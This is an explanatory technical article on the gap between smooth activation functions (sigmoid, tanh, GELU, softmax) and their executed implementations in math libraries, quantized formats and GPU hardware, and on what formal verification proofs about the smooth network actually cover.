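# How deployed networks approximate sigmoid, GELU and softmax, and what a proof about the smooth network covers

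## Smooth activations, their implementations and verification claims

A neural network computes an output by passing its input through a series of layers. Most layers multiply the incoming numbers by stored weights and add up the products. Between these layers, the network applies nonlinear functions, called activation functions, to the sums. Without them, any number of these layers would be equivalent to a single linear map. Many activation functions, such as the sigmoid and GELU, are smooth, and papers define them by formulas over the real numbers.

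No processor evaluates those formulas exactly, because a machine can represent only finitely many numbers, rounds after almost every operation, and has to build an exponential out of simpler steps. Each activation's name therefore refers to both the smooth function, which is the activation as mathematics defines it, and the executed function, which is the map from machine numbers to machine numbers that the deployed code and hardware compute.

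The gap between a smooth activation and its deployed approximation is too small to matter for most purposes. It matters more in formal verification, which tries to prove that a network respects a stated limit on every input in some region. A proof covers only the function its premises describe, so even a small gap can make a statement proven for the smooth network false for the one on the device.

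### Sigmoid, tanh, GELU and softmax

The sigmoid squeezes any real number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The hyperbolic tangent is the sigmoid rescaled to run from −1 to 1: $\tanh(x)=2\sigma(2x)-1$. Networks use both as gates, soft switches that scale another signal up or down. Current language models still depend on them. For example, vLLM, an open-source program for serving such models, implements SwiGLU, a layer that multiplies $x\,\sigma(x)$ by a second signal, and a variant for the Kimi models whose product includes both a tanh and a sigmoid.

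GELU, the Gaussian Error Linear Unit, comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*. They started from a random switch that keeps the input $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)$ and otherwise replaces it with zero, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls at or below $x$. GELU is the average outcome:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x)=x\,\Phi(x)=\frac{x}{2}\left(1+\operatorname{erf}\frac{x}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

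Here erf is the error function, an integral of the bell curve that can't be written in elementary functions. GELU passes large positive inputs through nearly unchanged, maps large negative ones to nearly zero, and dips to about −0.17 in between. It is the activation in BERT, GPT-2 and the Vision Transformer (Belano, Tortorella and colleagues, 2024, *A Flexible Template for Edge Generative AI with High-Accuracy Accelerated Softmax & GELU*). All three are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

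Softmax works on a whole vector at once and turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Belano and colleagues write it in the form that software normally computes, with the largest score $m$ subtracted first:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(x)_i=\frac{e^{x_i-m}}{\sum_j e^{x_j-m}},\qquad m=\max_j x_j$$

The subtraction cancels out in exact arithmetic, but on a machine it prevents overflow. With scores of 100 and 99, $e^{100}$ exceeds the largest finite 32-bit floating-point number. After the subtraction, the exponentials are $e^0$ and $e^{-1}$, which yield 0.731 and 0.269. Transformers apply softmax to their attention scores, which set how much each position in a text draws on every other position. Classifiers often end with a softmax too.

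### Three formulas under the name GELU

Hendrycks and Gimpel also gave two shortcuts that avoid erf:

$$\frac{x}{2}\left(1+\tanh\left[\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\left(x+0.044715x^3\right)\right]\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad x\,\sigma(1.702x)$$

"Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)" uses the tanh approximation in every experiment, so the accuracy figures it reports in support of GELU are for that approximation, not the exact function.

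The tanh formula differs from the exact GELU by at most about 0.00047, near $|x|=2.70$. The sigmoid formula differs by at most about 0.0203, near $|x|=2.27$, which is some forty times as much. Both formulas replace $\Phi$ with another S-shaped curve that has the same symmetry around zero, so the error at $x$ equals the error at $-x$ and a numerical search over one side is enough to find the maximum. At $x=2.27$, the sigmoid formula's error is about one per cent of the output. At $x=-2.27$ the output is much smaller, and the same error makes the formula return almost 1.8 times the exact value.

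| Input | $x\,\Phi(x)$, with erf | tanh formula | $x\,\sigma(1.702x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | −0.1587 | −0.1588 | −0.1542 |
| −2.27 | −0.0263 | −0.0260 | −0.0467 |
| −2.70 | −0.0094 | −0.0089 | −0.0270 |

All three forms are in use. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, computes GELU in the erf form unless the user selects tanh. Hugging Face maintains a large library of published models, and a comment in its activation code describes the sigmoid form as "fast but somewhat inaccurate". Its documentation nevertheless lists that form as the default for CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. CLIP was trained with the sigmoid form, so for this model the standard GELU is the approximation. OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation, warns of "an accuracy drop" when a user runs such weights with the standard GELU.

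The ambiguity also affects theoretical results. *Rational Neural Networks have Expressivity Advantages* (2026) proves that networks built from rational functions can approximate "the full GELU activation" on the interval from −1 to 1 within any error $\varepsilon$, at a size that grows only as $(\log\log(1/\varepsilon))^3$. The proof uses the tanh formula, which differs from the erf version, $x\,\Phi(x)$, by 0.00015 at $x=1$. A network that approximates the tanh formula within a far smaller $\varepsilon$ therefore still differs from the erf version by about 0.00015 at that point.

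### How machines store numbers

Floating-point numbers are the most common way of approximating real numbers on computers (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023, *Floating-point arithmetic*). Each one consists of a sign, a fixed number of significant bits and a power of two. The spacing between neighbouring numbers, called the ulp (unit in the last place), therefore doubles at every power of two. The standard 32-bit format has 24 significant bits, so the ulp is about $1.5\times10^{-8}$ for numbers between 1/8 and 1/4. Rounding to the nearest floating-point number introduces an error of at most half an ulp.

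Rounding to a coarse format does not reliably hide a change of formula. GELU(−1) is −0.158655253931 to twelve decimals. The nearest 32-bit number is −0.158655256033, an error of 0.14 ulp. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format from Google with only 8 significant bits, the nearest number is −0.158203125, an error of about 0.00045. The tanh formula gives −0.158808 at the same input, which differs from the erf value by about ten thousand ulps in 32 bits and a sixth of an ulp in bfloat16. Even so, the two values round to different bfloat16 numbers because the midpoint between two neighbours lies between them, and the tanh result becomes −0.1591796875.

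Quantization goes further and stores a small integer, the code, together with two constants that a whole group of numbers shares:

$$\text{value}=\text{scale}\times(\text{code}-\text{zero point})$$

With 8-bit codes from 0 to 255, a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 10, the representable values run from −0.2 to 4.9, a plausible range for GELU outputs. Storing GELU(−1) means dividing it by 0.02 to get −7.93, rounding to −8 and adding 10, which gives code 2. This code reads back as −0.16. The erf, tanh and sigmoid forms of GELU all produce code 2 for this input. For an input of −2.27, the erf and tanh forms produce code 9, while the sigmoid form produces code 8. Fixed-point arithmetic is the special case in which the zero point is 0 and the scale is a power of two.

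Rounding also breaks algebraic laws. In 32-bit arithmetic $(1+2^{-24})+2^{-24}$ equals 1, while $1+(2^{-24}+2^{-24})$ equals $1+2^{-23}$, so the order in which a program adds up a long sum affects the result. Rounding can also make a function decrease where it shouldn't. SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, is a replacement for the sigmoid that takes less compute. It never decreases in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a 32-bit example in which it does. SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, and an input three ulps larger produces an output one ulp smaller. This happens because floating-point numbers just above 16 are spaced twice as far apart as those just below, so the denominator $1+|x|$ lands halfway between two neighbours and rounds up, which lowers the quotient.

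### What a verifier proves

A verification claim has the form "for every input in this set, the output satisfies this condition", or in symbols

$$x\in D_{\mathrm{in}}\;\Rightarrow\; f(x)\in D_{\mathrm{out}}$$

The best-known example is adversarial robustness, where $D_{\mathrm{in}}$ contains every input within a small distance of a given image, and the condition is that the predicted class stays the same. This set usually contains too many inputs to test one by one, so a verifier analyzes the structure of $f$ instead.

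A verifier is sound if it never approves a false claim. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every claim, either with a proof or with a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may give up on a network that is in fact safe, which is a nuisance; an unsound one may approve a network that is unsafe. (Usage varies. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, call a method sound when every violation it reports is real.)

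Both properties are relative to the function that the verifier takes the network to be. Sena and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two neurons,

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-3x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+4x_2),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)=\max(0,u)$, and require an output of at least 2.7. At the input (0.749, 0.498) exact arithmetic gives 2.745. The output clears the limit with a slack of 0.045. In fixed point with six fractional bits they report 2.6867, a violation. The way of rounding is decisive here. Cutting both inputs down to a multiple of 1/64 and recomputing gives 2.6875, close to their figure, but rounding each input to the nearest multiple gives 2.75, which passes. This network contains no smooth activation at all, so arithmetic alone accounts for the failure.

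ReLU is the preferred activation for verification because it is piecewise linear. Each neuron is either off, with output 0, or on, with output equal to its input. Once the on/off pattern is fixed, the whole network is linear on the inputs that produce that pattern, and the claim becomes a set of linear inequalities that standard solvers handle exactly. But a network with $n$ neurons can have up to $2^n$ patterns. Manino and colleagues point out that the decision problem is NP-complete for the most popular architectures and properties, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. They add that networks beyond a few million neurons remain difficult to verify in practice.

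A sigmoid or GELU cannot be divided into a finite number of linear pieces. Sena and colleagues observe that many leading verifiers accept only piecewise-linear activations and that those with wider support often slow down considerably. A verifier can handle a smooth activation by bounding its curve with straight lines above and below. The proof still covers the smooth function because the curve stays between these bounds, but loose bounds can leave a true claim unproven.

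The other remedy is to replace the curve with a piecewise-linear surrogate that the verifier can treat exactly. Joining points on the sigmoid with straight segments of width $h$ gives an error of at most $h^2/8$ times the maximum of $|\sigma''|$, which is about 0.096. For $h=0.5$ the bound is about 0.003. Halving the width cuts the bound to a quarter but doubles the number of pieces, so the solver may have to examine more cases. The solver can now be sound and complete for the surrogate network, but applying its result to the original network requires a transfer argument, a further proof that the property also holds there. This proof has to account for errors in one layer feeding into the next.

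### The versions of one network

Between the verifier's model and the running system, a single trained network can exist in at least five versions:

- The surrogate network has piecewise-linear functions in place of its smooth activations. A solver can analyse it exactly, and usually nobody deploys it.
- The smooth network is the formula in the paper, with real-valued weights and error-free activations. Even here somebody has to choose one of the three GELUs.
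- The exported model file records the weights and the sequence of operations. In the common exchange format ONNX, the operator ONNX's *Gelu* has a setting that selects erf or tanh; it has no option for the sigmoid form, which an exporter must assemble from other operations. The file does not settle how a machine should compute erf or tanh, and Manino and colleagues find that such formats lack the implementation detail needed for verification at this level.
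- The compiled kernels are the routines that carry out each operation on a particular device. They need not follow the file. The user huenwei-arch reported that version 0.19.0 of the compiler TVM ignored the tanh setting and built the erf formula, a difference of about 0.00015 at $x=-1$. In vLLM the substitution is deliberate: on AMD's ROCm platform its PyTorch path replaces the tanh formula with the erf one, because the tanh version is unstable under PyTorch's compiler, while the custom kernel keeps tanh. The erf form is itself an approximation by this stage. Belano and colleagues trace PyTorch's "exact" GELU to a piecewise polynomial of seventh order.
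- The execution on a device is what the user gets. It depends on the whole deployment environment: number formats, libraries, kernels, order of operations and hardware. Manino and colleagues note that different algorithms for the same convolution already lead to different outputs.

A verifier's "safe" result applies to a function with particular activations and a particular arithmetic. The verifier may be sound for exact real arithmetic (theoretical soundness) but not for the network as executed (practical soundness), so readers need to know which version the claim covers.

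## How floating-point math libraries compute exp, tanh and erf

Sigmoid, tanh and softmax all contain an exponential, and GELU contains erf. On an ordinary processor, a math library computes these functions using additions, multiplications, divisions and operations on the bits of a number. Most libraries compute $e^x$ by moving the input into a short interval around zero, evaluating a polynomial there, and scaling the result.

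### Range reduction

No short polynomial follows the exponential over its whole range. Range reduction gets around this by splitting the input into a whole multiple of $\ln 2$ and a small remainder:

$$x=k\ln 2+r,\qquad |r|\le\tfrac12\ln 2\approx 0.3466,\qquad e^x=2^k\,e^r$$

Multiplying by $2^k$ changes only the exponent of a floating-point number, so this step adds no error unless the result overflows or underflows. For $x=5$, $5/\ln 2\approx 7.2135$ rounds to $k=7$, which leaves the remainder $r=5-7\ln 2\approx 0.14797$.

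The subtraction can introduce error because a machine can't store $\ln 2$ exactly and may also have to round the product $k\ln 2$. With $k=100$ in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounded product is too large by $2.1\times10^{-6}$, so $r$ is too small by that amount. An absolute error in $r$ becomes a relative error in $e^r$, which in this case is off by at least 17 ulps.

The usual remedy, Cody–Waite reduction, splits the constant in two. An older double-precision exp in musl, a compact C library for Linux, stores $\ln 2$ as 0.693147180369123816490 plus $1.90821492927058770002\times10^{-10}$. Double precision is the 64-bit format with 53 significant bits, and the last 21 bits of the larger part are zero. Since $k$ never needs more than 11 bits before exp overflows or underflows, the product of $k$ and the larger part fits into a double without rounding. A comment in DragonFly BSD's version of the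 algorithm marks this product as exact. The code subtracts the product first and then the small correction. Arm's 32-bit tanh, *tanhf 2u6*, subtracts the same two parts with fused multiply-adds, which compute a product and a sum with a single rounding.

A table can shrink the remainder further. Ng, in *exp.c*, a routine from 1988 that is still in the illumos operating system, writes large inputs as

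$$x=\left(k+\tfrac{j}{32}\right)\ln 2+r,\qquad |r|\le\tfrac{1}{64}\ln 2\approx 0.0108,$$

and looks up $2^{j/32}$. For $x=5$ this gives $k=7$, $j=7$ and $r\approx-0.0037$. A smaller remainder needs fewer polynomial terms for the same accuracy. The GNU C Library's double-precision exp, in Debian's *e_exp.c*, also combines a table with a short polynomial, and it still splits the constant into a high and a low part.

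### Minimax polynomials and Horner's rule

The library now has to approximate $e^r$ on the short interval. The Taylor series up to the fifth power is an obvious candidate:

$$p(r)=1+r\left(1+r\left(\tfrac12+r\left(\tfrac16+r\left(\tfrac1{24}+\tfrac{r}{120}\right)\right)\right)\right)$$

This nested form, called Horner's rule, needs only five multiplications and five additions because it avoids computing powers of $r$ separately. With $r=0.14797$, the brackets evaluate from the inside out to 0.04290, 0.17301, 0.52560 and 1.07777, and the whole expression to 1.15948. Multiplying the unrounded value by $2^7=128$ gives 148.413157, while $e^5$ is 148.413159.

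A Taylor polynomial is most accurate near zero. At $r=0.148$ the error is $1.5\times10^{-8}$, about an eighth of an ulp in 32-bit arithmetic, but at the edge of the interval it reaches $2.5\times10^{-6}$, or 21 ulps. Libraries therefore generally use a minimax polynomial, whose coefficients make the largest error on the interval as small as possible. Its error alternates between positive and negative peaks of equal height. The Remez algorithm finds the coefficients by adjusting them repeatedly until the peaks are level. At degree five, the largest error on this interval is about $7.6\times10^{-8}$, less than a thirtieth of the Taylor polynomial's, with the same number of operations.

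The older musl routine uses a rational function, a quotient of polynomials. It rests on the identity

$$e^r=1+\frac{2r}{R(r)-r},\qquad R(r)=r\,\frac{e^r+1}{e^r-1}=2+\frac{r^2}{6}-\frac{r^4}{360}+\cdots$$

$R$ takes the same value at $r$ and $-r$, so its polynomial approximation needs only even powers of $r$. With five fitted coefficients, the approximation is accurate to within $2^{-59}$ over the reduced interval. Even the three Taylor terms shown here give $e^{0.14797}$ with an error of only $6\times10^{-11}$. The method requires a division, which is slower than a multiplication on most processors.

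In Horner's rule, each step depends on the result of the previous one. The code in *tanhf 2u6* instead uses Estrin's scheme, which evaluates pairs of terms independently and combines them using powers of the input. According to a comment in that code, Arm's main routine for $e^x-1$ uses Horner's rule. The two schemes round at different points, so switching between them can change the last bits of the result.

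### How developers bound the error

The total error has three sources, and developers bound each of them separately before adding them up.

- The reduction error depends on how many bits of $\ln 2$ the two constants hold and on the rounding of $r$.
- The approximation error is the largest distance between the polynomial and $e^r$ on the interval. The Remez algorithm delivers an estimate of it together with the coefficients.
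- The rounding error comes from evaluating the polynomial on a machine. Each basic 32-bit operation has a relative error of at most $2^{-24}$ (away from overflow and underflow), and the analysis follows these errors through the remaining steps.

For the polynomial above, evaluated at $x=5$ in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding of $r$ contributes at most 0.07 ulp and the missing Taylor terms 0.13 ulp. The final addition can add 0.5 ulp. The other roundings together add at most 0.15 ulp, because they affect small numbers or shrink when multiplied by $r$. The total is about 0.85 ulp. It is easy to make mistakes when calculating error bounds like this by hand for a real library, so some developers use Gappa, a program by Guillaume Melquiond. *Correct Rounding of Elementary Functions in IEEE754 Formats* describes it as a way to get a certified tight bound on the error of evaluating a polynomial.

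### From exp to sigmoid, tanh and GELU

Computing the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$ takes one exponential, one addition and one division. At $x=-5$ the result is $1/(1+148.41316)\approx 0.0066929$, and nearly all of the relative error in $e^5$ reaches the output. At $x=5$ the exponential is about 0.0067, which is small compared with the 1 added to it, so the same relative error in the exponential is reduced by a factor of about 150 in the output.

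When the sigmoid is computed in 32-bit arithmetic as $1/(1+e^{-x})$, the result is exactly 1 for $x$ above about 16.64, because $e^{-x}$ is then less than half an ulp of 1 and the sum $1+e^{-x}$ rounds to 1. Rounding the sigmoid's true value to the nearest 32-bit number would give 1 only above about 17.33. A proof that the smooth sigmoid stays strictly below 1 is correct for every input, but that bound doesn't hold for the computed version.

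For tanh the obvious formula $(e^{2x}-1)/(e^{2x}+1)$ loses accuracy near zero. At $x=0.0001$, $e^{2x}$ is about 1.0002, and a rounding error that is tiny relative to 1 is thousands of ulps relative to the 0.0002 that the subtraction leaves. Libraries avoid this with expm1, a separate function that computes $e^x-1$ directly. In musl's *tanhf.c* the code works with the absolute value of $x$, restores the sign at the end, and selects a formula by size:

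| Size of $x$ | $t$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| above 10 | not needed | 1 |
| 0.5493 to 10 | expm1($2x$) | $1-2/(t+2)$ |
| 0.2554 to 0.5493 | expm1($2x$) | $t/(t+2)$ |
| $2^{-126}$ to 0.2554 | expm1($-2x$) | $-t/(t+2)$ |

All three formulas define the same function in exact arithmetic. The cut-off at 10 loses no accuracy, because for $x$ above about 9.01 the 32-bit number nearest to $\tanh x$ is already 1.

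The error function has no shortcut like $e^x=2^k e^r$, so libraries typically divide the positive axis into a few intervals and fit a separate polynomial or rational function to each. They handle negative inputs with $\operatorname{erf}(-x)=-\operatorname{erf}(x)$. For $x$ above about 3.92, $\operatorname{erf}(x)$ rounds to 1 in 32-bit floating point.

GELU then follows from its erf formula, but a small ulp error in erf doesn't guarantee a small one in GELU, because for negative inputs the addition in $1+\operatorname{erf}(x/\sqrt2)$ cancels most of the digits. At $x=-5$, a correctly rounded 32-bit erf is $-(1-10\times2^{-24})$, where the exact value has 9.62 in place of 10. The formula therefore returns $-1.490\times10^{-6}$ instead of $-1.433\times10^{-6}$, an error of 4 per cent, or roughly half a million ulps, although erf is off by less than half an ulp. The absolute error is only $5.7\times10^{-8}$,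 which would matter in few networks. Code that needs the relative accuracy can use $\frac{x}{2}\operatorname{erfc}(-x/\sqrt2)$, since erfc computes $1-\operatorname{erf}$ directly.

Machine-learning runtimes often use different routines to compute these functions. PyTorch's CPU code uses SLEEF, a library that evaluates a function on several inputs at once. SLEEF specifies an error bound of 1.0 ulp for 32-bit exp and expm1, but its reference for the CUDA versions, which run on Nvidia's graphics processors, gives no error figure for tanh. The bounds for exp and expm1 don't cover a sigmoid or GELU that a runtime builds from these functions.

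### Measured errors in current libraries

A 32-bit input has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a test of a one-input function can cover them all. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision* (Gladman, Innocente and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests for thirteen libraries, with each output compared to a high-precision reference. The table gives the largest errors in ulps, rounded up, for the 32-bit functions expf, tanhf and erff. No input produces a larger error under rounding to nearest on the tested hardware.

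| Library | expf | tanhf | erff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU libc 2.42 | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Intel Math Library 2025.2.1 | 0.506 | 0.514 | 0.780 |
| AMD LibM 5.1 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.531 |
| Newlib 4.5.0 | 0.911 | 2.19 | 0.968 |
| OpenLibm 0.8.7 | 0.911 | 2.19 | 0.943 |
| musl 1.2.5 | 0.502 | 2.19 | 0.968 |
| Apple 15.3.2 | 0.514 | 0.817 | 0.501 |
| LLVM libc 20.1.8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Microsoft (Visual Studio 2022) | 0.501 | 1.27 | 3.99 |
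| FreeBSD 14.3 | 0.911 | 2.19 | 0.890 |
| Arm Performance Libraries 25.07 | 0.502 | 2.59 | 1.93 |
| CUDA 12.8 | 1.94 | 1.82 | 1.04 |
| ROCm 6.2.4 (AMD graphics processors) | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.51 |

Even the least accurate entry, Microsoft's erff, has a relative error below $5\times10^{-7}$, far less than the gap between the erf and tanh formulas for GELU at $x=-1$.

Many of the expf error figures are just above half an ulp. A library can achieve this by computing in double precision and rounding to 32 bits once at the end, as a set of optional Arm routines in Newlib does. With a maximum error of 0.502 ulp, the result can differ from the nearest 32-bit number only when the exact value lies within 0.002 ulp of a midpoint between two neighbours, which should happen for at most a few inputs in a thousand. Apple's erff probably works this way too. Gladman and colleagues infer from its accuracy that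 it calls the double-precision function.

The value 2.19 appears four times in the tanhf column. Gladman and colleagues suspect that libraries with the same largest error at the same input share a code base. Much of musl's math code does descend from FreeBSD's, according to musl's documentation.

The figures also show that documentation describes the executed function only loosely. musl's *Mathematical Library* sets a goal of less than 1.5 ulps and lists the functions that miss it. Tanh is not on that list, yet its measured error is 2.19 ulps. The GNU C Library manual page *Errors in Math Functions* understates the library's accuracy. It states that the library does not aim for correct rounding in general and that its test suite flags only errors above 9 ulps, but tanhf and erff in version 2.42 return the nearest number for every input. Arm's comment in *tanhf 2u6* is more precise, giving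 a maximum of 2.58 ulps, which agrees with the measured 2.59 after rounding up, and an input near 0.0618 where the output is three floating-point numbers away from the correct one.

All these figures date from August 2025. Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2026) announced an update in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions* in August 2026 that lists more correctly rounded functions in GNU libc and LLVM libc, so some figures may have improved since.

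### Why only correct rounding fixes the result

An error bound of one ulp usually allows either of two numbers. According to a comment in the double-precision routine in DragonOS's *e_exp.c*, the algorithm would return 2.7182818284590455 for $e^1$, which is "well within the allowable error", but 2.718281828459045 is closer to the true value. The errors are 0.67 and 0.33 ulp, so both numbers satisfy the bound. The developers added a special case that returns the closer number for an input of 1, because that input is so important, but they did not do the same for other inputs.

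At a typical input, four or five floating-point numbers satisfy a bound of 2.19 ulps, more than under a tighter bound, so two libraries that both meet it can disagree. *Le projet CORE-MATH* (Sibidanov, Zimmermann and Glondu, 2022) gives an example of disagreement with the sine function. For the 32-bit input 1.01027, GNU libc 2.36 returns 0.846975386 and an Intel library returns 0.846975446, the next floating-point number up.

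A correctly rounded function returns the floating-point number nearest to the exact value, with a fixed rule for ties, so the mathematical function, the number format and the rounding mode determine every bit. Two correctly rounded libraries must therefore return identical results, even if one uses a table and the other a long polynomial. The CORE-MATH developers Lauter, Muller and colleagues say the reason to use such functions is that their results are reproducible "whatever the hardware, compiler or operating system".

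Correct rounding is difficult when the exact result falls almost halfway between two floating-point numbers, because a small error can then round it the wrong way. A library needs enough extra precision to decide these cases. The Rutgers Architecture and Programming Languages Lab's *RLIBM* project addresses them when designing the polynomial. For each input, it finds the interval of real values that round to the correct answer, then uses linear programming to find coefficients that place the polynomial's value at every input inside that input's interval. Because any value in the interval rounds correctly, this allows more choice of coefficients than approximating the exact value as closely as possible.

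CORE-MATH, an open-source collection of functions meant for integration into existing libraries, has largely overcome the old objection that correct rounding is slow, at least for 32-bit numbers. *The CORE-MATH Project* reports a full set of correctly rounded 32-bit functions from the C99 standard, with speeds similar to the GNU library of the time and in some cases up to three times as fast. LLVM aims for correct rounding by default in its C library. The IEEE 754 standard still only recommends correct rounding for functions such as exp, though the Rutgers group and others want the next version to require it.

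Double precision lags behind because nobody can test all $2^{64}$ inputs. Gladman and colleagues search for inputs that give large errors, so their double-precision figures are only lower bounds on the largest error. As of February 2026, they had found at least one library with a correctly rounded version of every one-input C99 function except atan, cosh, sinh and tanh. CORE-MATH, which was not one of the libraries they compared, offers these four.

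Switching to better library code also changes the function that runs. GNU libc used to compute 32-bit tanh from expm1, as Debian's older copy of *s_tanhf.c* shows. Sibidanov's later *s_tanhf.c* replaces that method with correctly rounded code from CORE-MATH. A program that calls tanhf can therefore return different bits after a system upgrade, even if neither the program nor the model file has changed. Version 2.43 imported more functions from CORE-MATH, including erf, according to release notes quoted in *Mathematical functions* (ubhofmann, 2026).

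Without correct rounding, a library's name and version may not be enough to identify the exact function it computes. GNU libc and the Intel Math Library select different code at run time depending on the processor, for example to use fused multiply-adds. Gladman and colleagues add that a single compiled program can return different results on Intel and AMD processors, because the two implement the approximate reciprocal and reciprocal-square-root instructions differently.

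A proof about a network with such activations can either assume a specific library or cover every function within a stated ulp bound. Manino and colleagues supply verifiers with explicit code from musl and CORE-MATH so that proofs can take the first approach. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders and Inexact Activation Implementations* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) takes the second. It shows that, under mild conditions, networks with inexact implementations of sigmoid, tanh or GELU can still exactly represent every function between given sets of floating-point numbers. The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't limit how far the output of an already trained network moves when the library changes.

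A function that is correctly rounded in one rounding mode may not be in another. AMD's tanhf is correctly rounded to nearest, but with rounding towards zero it returns 1 at an input near 9.011, where the correct result is the largest float below 1. A correctly rounded exp also does not make the sigmoid built on it correctly rounded, but it does make the sigmoid reproducible if the addition and division are computed as written, because IEEE 754 requires both to be correctly rounded. The sigmoid loses that guarantee if a compiler replaces the division with an approximate reciprocal instruction.

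## How GPUs compute exponentials for softmax

Large language models, which mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), compute an exponential for every pair of positions that attention compares. For a text of 10,000 positions, that can mean 100 million exponentials in a single attention head. GPUs have a dedicated circuit for such functions, the special function unit, which returns an approximate result with one instruction, far fewer than a library routine needs. But the unit is slow compared with the circuits that multiply matrices, so one recent attention kernel computes some of the exponentials without it.

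### The special function unit

The usual design combines a small table with quadratic interpolation. To compute $2^x$, the circuit splits $x$ into a whole number, which only changes the exponent of the result, and a fraction $f$ between 0 and 1. The leading bits of $f$ select a table entry with three coefficients, and the remaining bits $d$ go into a short polynomial:

$$2^f\approx c_0+c_1d+c_2d^2$$

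Suppose the table has 64 entries and $x=-2.7$, which splits into the whole number −3 and the fraction 0.3. Entry 19 starts at $19/64=0.296875$, which leaves $d=0.003125$. The three terms 1.2284805, 0.0026610 and 0.0000029 add up to 1.2311444. Dividing by $2^3$ gives 0.1538931, which is correct to seven decimals.

With 64 entries, the best quadratics stay within about 0.11 ulp of $2^f$ in 32-bit arithmetic. Actual units are less accurate, probably because they store short coefficients and drop low-order bits. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) compared NVIDIA's hardware exponential with a double-precision reference on 4 million random inputs between 0 and 1. The largest relative error was $1.41\times10^{-7}$, or 1.2 to 2.4 ulps depending on where the result falls between 1 and 2.

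The same kind of circuit can compute reciprocals, square roots, logarithms and sines, with different coefficients for each function. Programs use this circuit through PTX, which NVIDIA's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 7.0* describes as a common instruction set that compilers map to specific machines. The PTX instruction for $2^x$ is ex2.approx.

The Turing generation of GPUs added a tanh instruction to the unit. Juffa (2021), in *Hardware-accelerated tanh() on Turing*, measured its maximum error as 133.96 ulps, a relative error of $1.113\times10^{-5}$. In GELU's tanh formula, an error of that size would shift the output at $x=-1$ by about $4\times10^{-6}$, far less than the difference between the tanh and erf formulas. At $x=-4$ the sum $1+\tanh(\cdot)$ is only about $3.5\times10^{-5}$, so the same error would change the output by nearly a third, although the output itself is only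 about −0.00007.

Different GPUs can implement the same PTX instruction differently, so its outputs can depend on the GPU. *PTX Math*, an open-source project, provides bit-accurate software versions of ex2.approx and six other approximate instructions, but not tanh. It selects the version according to the GPU architecture. A verifier could use these versions to reason about the hardware's actual outputs.

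### Error bounds and their status

The ordinary library function expf still uses this unit. According to the forum post *A more accurate, performance-competitive implementation of expf()*, CUDA's expf relies on the hardware instruction for $2^x$ and has a maximum error of 2.31917 ulps. NVIDIA's *Floating-Point Computation*, a chapter of the current CUDA guide, lists a maximum error of 2 ulps for expf, tanhf and erff.

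The two figures for expf are compatible. NVIDIA measures error from the correctly rounded result, which can itself be half an ulp from the exact value. A documented error of 2 ulps therefore allows an error of up to 2.5 ulps from the smooth function, and a proof should use 2.5. Gladman and colleagues measured 1.94 ulps for expf in CUDA 12.8, so the forum post probably describes a different version of the library.

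For bfloat16 and the 16-bit half-precision format, the guide lists an error of 0 ulps for exp and tanh, so the functions are correctly rounded, as far as NVIDIA's tests show. Each format has only 65,536 bit patterns, so anyone with the hardware can check the claim for every input.

NVIDIA states that its error bounds come from "extensive, though not exhaustive, testing" and are not guaranteed. Older editions of the guide carried the same warning, which Intel's *CUDA vs OpenCL math builtin precision* quotes. At least one bound was wrong. In *Larger than expected / documented error in erfcinvf()*, a user reported an error of 4 ulps in CUDA 8.0, where the documented maximum was 2. Few networks use erfcinvf, the inverse of erfc, but NVIDIA's bounds for expf and tanhf also come from non-exhaustive testing and are not guaranteed.

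A proof that relies on one of these bounds shows that the property holds if expf stays within the bound on every input the network can produce. If expf exceeds the bound on even one of those inputs, the proof is still valid but doesn't establish the property for the device. Because expf takes a single 32-bit input, a user can check the bound by testing every possible input, as Gladman and colleagues did. If the bound holds, the result covers the tested library version on the tested GPU. NVIDIA warns that functions outside the IEEE 754 standard may give different results on different device architectures, so each new combination of library version and GPU needs its own test.

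### What a fast-math flag changes

A compiler flag can change the executed function without any edit to the source code or the model file. NVIDIA's flag `--use_fast_math` has several effects:

- Results below the normal range become zero. In 32-bit arithmetic $e^{-88}$ is about $6\times10^{-39}$, which is too small for a normal number but still representable with reduced precision as a subnormal one. With the flag it becomes 0, and so does a softmax weight of that size, although every weight is positive in exact arithmetic.
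- Division and square root become approximate. According to *Math Intrinsics*, an unofficial analysis of NVIDIA's assembler, a correctly rounded reciprocal takes a sequence of instructions with Newton–Raphson refinement, while an approximate one takes a single instruction on the special function unit. For the reciprocal of 3, a refinement step turns an estimate of 0.333 into $0.333\times(2-3\times0.333)=0.333333$. The flag affects the final division in both the sigmoid and softmax.
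- The compiler may turn a multiplication and an addition into a fused multiply-add. NVIDIA's compiler does this by default, so leaving out the flag doesn't prevent it. NVIDIA illustrates the effect with $x^2-1$ at $x=1.0008$ in five-digit decimal arithmetic. Separate steps give $1.6000\times10^{-4}$, while the fused operation gives the more accurate $1.6006\times10^{-4}$.
- Calls to some library functions, including expf, turn into calls to faster intrinsics such as `__expf`.

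Numba's *CUDA Fast Math* describes the same changes to basic arithmetic for GPU programs written in Python.

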